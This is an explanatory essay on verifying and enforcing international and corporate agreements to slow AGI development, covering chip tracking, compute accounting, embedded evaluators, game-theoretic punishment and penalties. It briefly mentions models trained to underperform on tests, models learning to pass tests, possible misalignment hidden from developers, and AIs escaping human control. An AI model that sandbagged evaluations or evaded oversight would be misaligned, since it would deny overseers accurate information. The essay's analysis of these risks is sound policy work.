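*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. In its example, a developer with a million chips could complete the run in 29 days. To make it take 100 times as long, the other parties would have to ensure that a defector could hide no more than 10,000 chips. They would have to lower this limit as algorithms improved.

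### Finding the chips

In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and they need highly specialised lithography machines, which inspectors could also track. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent secret chip production for years, though a very capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips.

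Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. There are millions of them, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register. They propose that states declare where their chips are and let inspectors count a random sample. Cameras would then record whether anyone moved the chips. States could make this easier by concentrating the chips in a few large data centres, where companies would still own and use them.

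Random sampling is a good way to detect whether declared chips have been moved. If a state declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check for 50 randomly chosen chips have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling at declared sites cannot reveal chips that the state never declared.

Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody has tampered with the chips. In *Part III* of their series on sealed chips that can enforce an agreement, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose testing one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If they slipped in 10,000, which would be enough for the eight-year training run above, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But a defector that only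 wants to copy a powerful model out of a secure data centre may need just one compromised chip, which the test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching.

Satellites and electricity records can help without the other state's permission. With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide, and Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. A site with 5,000 chips would draw about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre, of which the world has tens of thousands. If a defector can train one model across twenty such sites, it can use 100,000 chips without building anything conspicuous. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so they would verify small data centres as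 well.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a complete map of the world's chips would not show what anyone was using them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

1. The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
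3. The developer has accounted for all use of its known data centres.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A defector would cheat where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a false statement about any of the first three claims 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time, the whole system is 40 per cent reliable. Spending more on testing declared models would not improve that figure.

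For known data centres, the main proposal is compute accounting. The developer records what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trust. The developer passes if the results match and the confirmed work leaves too little chip time for a forbidden training run.

Small gaps in monitoring matter when a state has many chips. If a state declares a million chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time, the remaining time is equivalent to running 50,000 chips continuously. That would be enough to complete the run of 10²⁷ operations in about 19 months. Inspectors could measure power use to narrow the gap, but a state that knew what they were looking for might disguise one kind of work as another.

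A physical restriction could avoid some of this difficulty. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, which send out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

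Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. It might not detect a smaller project, such as a few dozen chips running a dangerous model that is already trained.

### What people can reveal

Engineers and managers may know about a breach that no instrument has detected. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, letting inspectors interview staff, and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology and have precedents in arms control.

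Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. If 500 people know, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is above 99 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. As AI systems take over research and engineering, a defector will need fewer people. Whistleblowing could therefore work well early in the race but poorly near its end, when a breach would be most dangerous.

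Intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites without anyone's consent. But they may be unwilling to show their evidence to other governments for fear of exposing their sources, and without it, their own government may struggle to persuade the others to respond. Any disagreement that results adds to detection time, even if the agency found the breach immediately.

### How much of this is ready

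The three studies broadly agree that states could start with inspectors and whistleblowers, and that most of the more advanced methods need further work:

| Method | Estimated readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registers, chip counts and cameras | Available now | States have to admit foreign inspectors and find the chips they have not tracked |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available with little preparation | A small, loyal team could keep a secret |
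| Devices added to existing chips or networks | Several months (Harack and colleagues) to three years (Scher and Thiergart) | Both sides have to trust the devices, and analysing their data is still partly an unsolved problem |
| New security features inside AI chips | At least two years, plus the time needed to replace older chips | States may not trust the companies that design and make the chips |

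Estimates for added devices vary widely partly because they assume different designs. Harack and colleagues assume simple hardware that monitors network traffic, while Scher and Thiergart assume a tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor and include a year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues' figure is also the optimistic end of their estimate, and they acknowledge many open questions about building such a system at scale.

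Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. States can already verify that they are pooling resources in a joint project. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which teams act as a cheating state, to find out which weaknesses matter most.

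These estimates assume that governments make a serious effort, so waiting does not bring verification any closer. If a race lasts only two or three more years, its parties will have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and informants. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but each government chooses what to report.

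A promise to share money is much easier to check. Harack and colleagues leave such payments out of their study because anyone can see whether the money has arrived. A promise to share the best model is harder to check, because the recipients need to know that the winner has not kept a better one for itself. Baker and colleagues' methods could in principle confirm this by revealing the winner's other models.

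### What inspectors might give away

Inspections that are open enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets worth stealing or targets worth attacking. Harack and colleagues draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that this trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. Each side needs enough openness from its rival to detect a breach, but can tolerate only so much itself before inspections endanger its own security. If one side needs more openness than the other can tolerate, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, even if both would prefer to stop racing.

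Concern about exposing secrets can hinder verification. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn about the organisations that protected his regime, and that foreign powers would use the information to attack it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of verification, partly because inspectors would need to see so much of the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

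AI makes the problem worse in some ways. Unlike a missile, a model is a file that a spy could copy during an inspection. An inspector who learns a better training method could help a rival catch up without copying anything. A state that feared losing the race could also use a list of data centres to locate targets for a strike.

Harack and colleagues describe a technical way to reveal less. It has four steps:

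1. While a developer's chips work, the chips or the network equipment produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The developer later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the data matches the codes and test whether it complies with the rules.
4. The other side receives only the results.

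In theory, each side learns only whether its rival has kept the agreement, but both have to trust the hardware. Some leading chips can already produce such codes, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable states. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could make false reports look genuine. A manufacturer could also hide a back door in a chip, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

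Separate network devices could use older, simpler chips that both sides could make together or test thoroughly. Inspectors would then have to check that no data could bypass the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest another design, in which each side supplies one of two security processors and the chip locks if their outputs differ. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors.

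The neutral data centre would be a tempting target, since it would handle both sides' secrets. Test results can also be misleading even when the hardware works perfectly, because a developer could train a model to perform badly on the tests.

States could also protect themselves by delaying inspections until the information was less sensitive, but this may leave too little time to respond to a breach. If a breach takes 145 days to succeed and the response takes 90, the breach must be detected within 55 days, so a 60-day delay would be too long.

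### Evaluators inside companies

Companies in the same country have less reason to fear an attack on their data centres, but they still want to protect their trade secrets. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He called embedding evaluators the key step for making commitments to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

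Anthropic began admitting evaluators a month later. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were receiving employee-like access and would publish their results. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

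OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but the White House accord, which both companies signed, requires less. A company could satisfy it with an outside auditor who doesn't work inside the company or use its internal tools.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what outsiders can establish. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned (working against what their developers intend) without Anthropic knowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. They worked under an arrangement that predated the embedded team and saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

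They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

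Even this limited access allowed outsiders to correct a picture that the public could not have checked. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's account, so they could not tell whether it left out anything important. They could find weaknesses in the safety argument but could not show that the models were safe.

METR had far more access for two reviews that it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. If an agreement has a trigger that a company would otherwise judge for itself, an evaluator with good access can dispute the company's judgement before it becomes the only one available.

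The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the public may still have to take on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

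Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing the details could speed up the race. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI might trust it, especially if METR had the same access to OpenAI's work. The Chinese government would be much less likely to trust an American nonprofit that works in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company could not send them away, but it would not make them more credible to a foreign rival.

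How easily evaluators can detect a breach also depends on what they have to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verification because companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and training may just teach models to do well on the available tests. This is a strong objection to an agreement that requires models to be "safe", but a much weaker one to an agreement to wait 60 days between models or to stay below a certain amount of computing power. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check either limit without having to measure safety. Developers that want a verifiable agreement should therefore prefer limits on time and computing power, even though these are only rough substitutes for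 safety.

### When a winner expels the inspectors

Inspections show only what a developer is doing now, which is why Harack and colleagues exclude promises about intentions from their study. A developer that plans to break its promise after winning can pass every inspection until then, so better inspections cannot solve the commitment problem by themselves.

The winner could then expel the inspectors. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The expulsion was a clear warning, and other countries had almost four years to act on it, but they failed to stop the test. A race winner's rivals would recognise the breach just as quickly, but they would already have lost the ordinary means of responding to it.

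## Punishing signatories that defect

Once the other parties have caught a defector, they need a way to leave it worse off than if it had complied. During the race, they can always stop cooperating themselves, and the fear of this may be enough to deter defection.

### When future punishment is enough

Game theorists describe the prisoner's dilemma with four payoffs:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a player gets by racing while its rival holds back.
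- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both race.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by holding back while its rival races.

Suppose that two developers play this game round after round. Each holds back until the other races, and after that it races for ever, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is the discount factor. Holding back for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Racing brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

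δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses this condition to study cooperation between people and AI. If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Developers with a discount factor of 0.9 can therefore sustain an agreement, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.

Now suppose that each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, after which the loser can no longer punish anyone. The effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and cooperation fails. With *R* and *P* unchanged, the threat of punishment can outweigh only a limited temptation:

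| Chance that the race ends each round | Effective discount factor | Largest *T* that punishment can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0.90 | 21 |
| 10 per cent | 0.81 | 11.5 |
| 25 per cent | 0.68 | 7.2 |
| 50 per cent | 0.45 | 4.6 |

Punishment therefore weakens as the race nears its end. The temptation to defect probably grows, because a late breach is more likely to win.

As with exchange in small steps, it helps if nobody knows exactly when the race will end. In an experiment in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds with the payoffs above, without knowing how many rounds there would be. They cooperated about nine times in ten, right up to the last round. But developers would probably have a better idea of when the race would end as their systems approached AGI.

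Slow detection also weakens punishment. If a defector receives *T* for *n* rounds before anyone responds, the agreement holds only if δⁿ ≥ 0.5. It can survive a delay of up to six rounds when δ is 0.9, three when δ is 0.81, and one when δ is 0.68.

The other signatories must also be willing to carry out the threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can either race ahead of safety research or keep pace with it. The threat to race for ever is believable when the risk of disaster is moderate, because a company whose rival is racing does best by racing too. If the risk is very high, the threat isn't believable, but the companies don't need it because neither wants to race.

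Their formula also gives the longest delay in detection that an agreement can survive. In the earlier case, profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race and by 10 per cent if both keep pace. Suppose also that a company's own racing raises its profits by 50 per cent a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 30 per cent, and both companies discount future profits at 30 per cent. The agreement then survives a delay of about eight months if racing carries a 12 per cent yearly risk of disaster, and about four and a half years if the risk is 20 per cent. These delays are overestimates, because the race in the model has no finish line.

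### Knowledge as the reward

A return to racing hurts everyone, so developers might prefer a penalty that mainly hurts the defector. They could, for example, share something valuable during the race and withhold it after a breach. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a deal between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology.

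In each round, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery may complete transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage and the other state a lasting loss. Research may also cause accidents that harm both. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the sharing stops and the race resumes permanently.

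Whether both states want the deal depends on how far the leader is ahead. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader that is three or more discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing because it would probably win anyway. The deal therefore works only if the gap is two. Where ordinary discoveries bring smaller benefits, a wide gap is less of an obstacle, because a distant laggard may accept a deal or give up without one.

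Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share, because it then has more to lose from a race. In the same example, if the loss from coming second falls from 4 to 1 per round for both the leader and the laggard, the leader refuses to share regardless of the gap.

Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing knowledge can work where payments don't. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to return, and the leader then stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate. In other cases, only payments work.

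The deal can sometimes work without inspections. The laggard may have little reason to research in secret if AGI is far away and an accident would expose the secret work. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. Both versions work best when any one discovery is unlikely to be the last one needed for AGI, so they too are weakest when AGI is close.

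The larger limitation is that the leader never shares its final discovery. The laggard agrees to lose the race in return for benefits along the way, but gets no part of the winnings. A state that expected the winner to dominate it would probably refuse the deal unless it had almost no chance of winning.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only restricted them, so the superpowers added a promise to share civilian technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on recipients joining non-proliferation agreements. The record is mixed, since some studies found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because a method that improves an ordinary model may also bring its owner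 closer to AGI.

### Sanctions on those who promised

Punishing everyone who develops AI quickly could do harm if the technology turns out to be fairly safe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines this in an evolutionary model, in which developers gradually copy the most successful strategies. A safe developer spends resources on precautions and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer spends nothing on them and advances *s* steps, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains. The first to finish gets a large prize.

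Let *p* be the probability that a developer which always ignores safety suffers such a disaster. Developers as a group do better by being safe if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize, so safety spreads without help only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers together | What they tend to do without sanctions | Effect of sanctions |
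|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33 per cent | Fast, unsafe development | Fast, unsafe development | Strong, cheap sanctions slow useful development |
| 33 to 78 per cent | Safe development | Fast, unsafe development | Sanctions can make safety more common |
| Above 78 per cent | Safe development | Safe development | Little change |

Copying a rival's last move does not help in this model. A developer that starts safely against an unsafe rival has already fallen behind by the time it can respond, and the prize is so large that this matters more than anything it does later. Sanctions work by slowing the unsafe developer, though they also slow the developer that imposes them. If they bring both to a halt, the punishing strategy has an advantage over unsafe development throughout the middle range.

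Developers can instead reward safe rivals by helping them go faster. Rewards do not slow useful development when the risk is low. But they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, and safe developers do better if they accept rewards without giving any.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares sanctions on all unsafe developers with sanctions only on those that promised to be safe. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and openly go fast, so sanctions no longer hold back useful work. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish signatories that cheat. They also race against anyone who has not signed, so refusing brings no advantage. The results are similar when an outside institution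 does the punishing. However, some developers sign and then cheat if punishment does little harm to them compared with the harm it does to the punisher.

This is a good argument for basing penalties on promises, but it relies on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. A catastrophe involving AGI could harm everyone, so fast development would be best for the world in fewer cases, and a developer that openly refuses to sign could be as dangerous as one that signs and then defects. Stafford and Trager also object that evolutionary models leave out strategic choice. A few companies in a one-time race to build AGI would have little chance to learn by copying one another.

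People do retaliate in such games, though not always helpfully. In the 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an unplanned analysis found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The planned comparison found no significant difference when the maximum risk of losing everything was raised from 60 to 90 per cent. This is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that making a penalty more severe may deter less than expected.

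The researchers also modeled strategies that respond to an opponent's last move. At the highest risk, the most successful strategy starts safely and then responds in kind, which qualifies the earlier finding that such strategies do not help. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and to language models, whose policies were more extreme than people's. This is a reason to be cautious about letting AI systems decide when to retaliate.

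### Penalties for companies

The White House Accord carries no penalties, so an effective agreement between companies would have to add some. The options differ in who decides, how much they hurt the punisher and how much harm a mistake would do:

| Penalty | Who decides | Cost to the punisher | What someone has to prove | Harm if the company is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Regulator and courts | Low | A broken rule | The state can repay it |
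| Suspended licence | Regulator and courts | Loss of a useful product | A broken rule, or failure to show compliance | Lost time |
| Contract damages | Court or arbitrator | Legal costs | A breach and the resulting loss | The other party can repay them |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | Supplier or government | Lost sales | Whatever the supply contract requires | Lost time and customers |
| Expulsion from an industry body | Other members | Less influence over the company | A breach of the body's rules | Damaged reputation |
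| Private lawsuit | Court | Legal costs | Illegal conduct | Legal costs and delay |

Existing fines are small compared with the value of reaching AGI first. California's limit of $1 million per violation would not deter a company that spends billions on computing. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion, which might still be worth paying for a better chance of reaching AGI first.

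A penalty measured in time would remain a better deterrent than a fine as the prize grew. If a company could gain 30 days by skipping a compulsory wait, and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught by inspectors, a suspension of more than 60 days would cost it more time on average than it gained. A government could impose this by suspending the company's licence to train or use new models. But a government that depended on those models, or feared that China would overtake, might only fine the company.

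Companies could also put penalties in a contract with one another, if antitrust law allowed it. The contract could fix the amount in advance. Otherwise, an injured company would have to show how much it lost by holding back while its rival raced, which would be close to guesswork. A deposit of the kind Tan proposes would make the penalty easier to collect. However, a penalty that deterred a breach early in the race might be too small near the end.

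Cutting off a developer's access to chips or cloud services would hurt it quickly, but would also hurt the supplier. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, it would lose a customer that recently provided about 11 per cent of its revenue. A supplier may also be a rival. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and would benefit if Anthropic had to stop. The companies could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance that suppliers must suspend service when an independent panel finds a breach, and may not do so otherwise.

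An industry body could expel a defector. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that developers could also stop sharing knowledge with a defector and damage its reputation, which would make it harder for the defector to recruit staff. Expulsion matters most if a company needs its membership. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Operators have good reason to listen to the institute because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and a government regulator can close a dangerous plant.

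AI companies have no comparable arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, but a company that left could keep selling its models. If the other members jointly refused to do business with it, they might face an antitrust case. An AI industry body would be much stronger if insurers or a regulator required membership and an outside panel heard appeals.

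Private lawsuits can proceed even if no regulator or rival is willing to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

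The suit does not try to enforce an agreement between developers, but a court order against all five companies would remove much of their fear of being overtaken by domestic rivals. Similar suits might target a company that misled the public about keeping a safety pledge. However, a court may be reluctant to halt an industry, appeals could outlast the race, and an order would not bind Chinese developers. Using executives' warnings against them could also lead them to stop warning people, which would make honest agreements harder to reach.

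### Penalties for states

A state has no regulator above it, so other states must agree on a penalty and impose it themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A council led by the United States and China would rule on suspected breaches, and an accused state would have five days to reply. The council could then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or impose sanctions.

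The treaty also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. Disabling them would be fast and put little burden on the other states. The council would only have to show that verification had failed, not that a secret training run had taken place. But a mistake could shut down AI services that a whole country relied on. The United States and China would also sit on the council that judged them, and each would have good reason to obstruct a ruling against itself.

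Suspending benefits works best when a defector needs a continuing supply. Scher and colleagues are more willing to let members buy AI chips than the machines that make them. Chips usually last only a few years, but a state with its own factories could leave the treaty and keep producing chips. The draft also lets the council limit yearly chip production so that states cannot build up a large stock before withdrawing.

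Trade measures are slower and usually hurt both sides. A tariff on a defector's goods raises prices for the punishing country's own buyers, and the defector can retaliate. Countries that trade heavily with the defector may prefer to let others punish it. A state that expected to win the race might accept a few years of reduced trade, so these measures suit minor or repeated breaches better than a final attempt to reach AGI.

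The remaining penalty is to resume racing. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. No court or council has to approve first, so the threat is difficult to block.

The threat may still fail because a state that left the agreement over its rival's breach would start from behind. Another difficulty, according to Stafford and Trager, is that those who care most about safety may be unable to threaten convincingly to race dangerously. They could threaten to help a safer rival instead.

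The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that violations can be hard to prove and slow to punish. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Its departure freed both countries to build such missiles, so the penalty did not restore Russia's compliance. A race to AGI could end long before a five-year dispute did.

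### Mistakes, smaller penalties and a way back

An agreement that ends at the first sign of cheating is dangerous if inspectors sometimes make mistakes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses an arrangement in which everyone cooperates until an alarm and then defects for ever. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and each round has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Deterrence is still possible if a real breach has at least a 21 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 11 per cent without false alarms. But even if everyone is honest, the agreement is more likely than not to collapse within 14 rounds.

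A shorter punishment can deter cheating with much smaller losses. With these payoffs, a defector gains 2 in the round in which it cheats and loses 2 in each round of racing that follows. If detection is certain, two rounds of racing are enough, because the defector loses 3.4 after discounting. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, three rounds are enough. Racing forever would raise the loss to 18, but the extra severity adds nothing to deterrence, and innocent parties would bear it after a false alarm.

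Han, Pereira and Lenaerts recommend penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. A late report might lead only to more inspections, while a company that skipped a 30-day wait might face a suspension of several months. A secret training run could release the other parties from their own limits. Han et al. suggest that repeated violations may require stronger punishment when the offender is close to winning.

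Refusing an inspection needs its own penalty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can either presume that a party which refuses is hiding a breach or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Presuming a breach is riskier. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because Iraq's record of obstruction suggested that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles. A fixed penalty for obstruction would let the other parties respond without having to guess whether the refusal hid a breach.

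A defector also needs a reason to return. If it expects permanent exclusion, its best remaining option may be to race as fast as it can. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can respond to a violation with assistance, a warning or the suspension of treaty rights. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, the other parties agreed to help it if it followed a new timetable. Russia stopped producing the main chemicals at the end of 2000.

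Returning to an AI agreement would be harder, because a defector keeps what it has learned. The other signatories could require it to delete the forbidden model, admit permanent inspectors and wait until the rest had caught up. This would remove most of the gain from a breach, though the defector's researchers would still know which methods had worked. The defector would also return only if the terms were at least as good for it as continuing to race.

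Giving a defector repeated warnings becomes dangerous near the end of the race. Three warnings, each followed by a month to comply, would take about 90 days, longer than the 72-day breakout time in an earlier example. The parties could instead agree that a serious accusation stops the disputed work immediately and that all of them pause while a panel investigates. An innocent developer would then lose time but keep its place among the parties, and a false accuser would gain little because it would have to stop too. However, developers outside the agreement could keep working during the pause.

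## Dealing with actors that never sign

The penalties in an agreement apply only to those who signed it, and a treaty generally creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. But members can still change what a holdout gains by staying out. The right method depends on why the holdout stays out and what it needs from the members.

| Holdout | Usual motive | Tools that fit | Main difficulty |
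|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Distrusts the deal or expects to come out of it worse off | Better terms, inspections, access to chips and models | Pressure may confirm its suspicions |
| Company seeking an edge | Profit, or fear of being overtaken | A law that binds everyone, loss of chips or customers | Its government may want it to win |
| Publisher of open model weights | Belief in openness, or a wish to undercut the leaders | Rules that apply before release | Nobody can recall a published model |
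| Small or secret project | Hopes that nobody will notice | Chip tracking, rewards for informants | Members cannot bargain with a project they have not found |

Companies are usually the easiest holdouts to deal with, because their governments can turn a voluntary agreement into law. An American statute would bind Google and Meta, for example, even though they could stay out of the Paris Call.

Other holdouts can build on published weights, so members have to influence a publisher before it releases a model, for example by making its access to chips depend on safety tests.

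### Inducements

The mildest approach is to make joining more attractive. Suppose that a holdout has a 5 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 and would spend 3 on the race. Racing is worth 2 to it on average, so if it cares only about money, an offer worth more than 2 should persuade it to stop. A holdout with a 30 per cent chance and the same costs would want more than 27. Weak holdouts are therefore cheap to win over, but paying them could encourage others to start AI projects just to be paid for stopping.

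Members can offer a holdout access to models or computing power, or a share of future profits. Profits are the least convincing offer, because the holdout would have to trust whoever won the race. Access to a model over the internet is useful immediately, and members can withdraw it if the holdout starts racing again.

Chips would probably tempt Chinese developers most. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But a holdout also needs chips to race. Members could make supplying them less dangerous by offering chips under inspection, or chips with connections too slow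 for large training runs.

### Clubs

A club gives benefits to its members and penalizes outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one for climate policy in 2015. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, countries do little to cut emissions without such a penalty, because each benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes. Small tariffs can hold a large club together if the carbon price is modest, but high prices make this much harder.

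The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose that slowing AI development, as the club requires, costs a country 8 and makes it safer by an amount worth 3. The country will join only if staying out would cost it at least 5. If it sells goods worth 200 a year to club members, and its exporters absorb all of the club's 3 per cent tariff, staying out costs it 6 and it joins. If the club includes only half of those customers, staying out costs it 3 and it doesn't join. A club therefore has to be fairly large before it can attract reluctant countries.

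The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had joined. Members then stopped buying ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling them any. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help them. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

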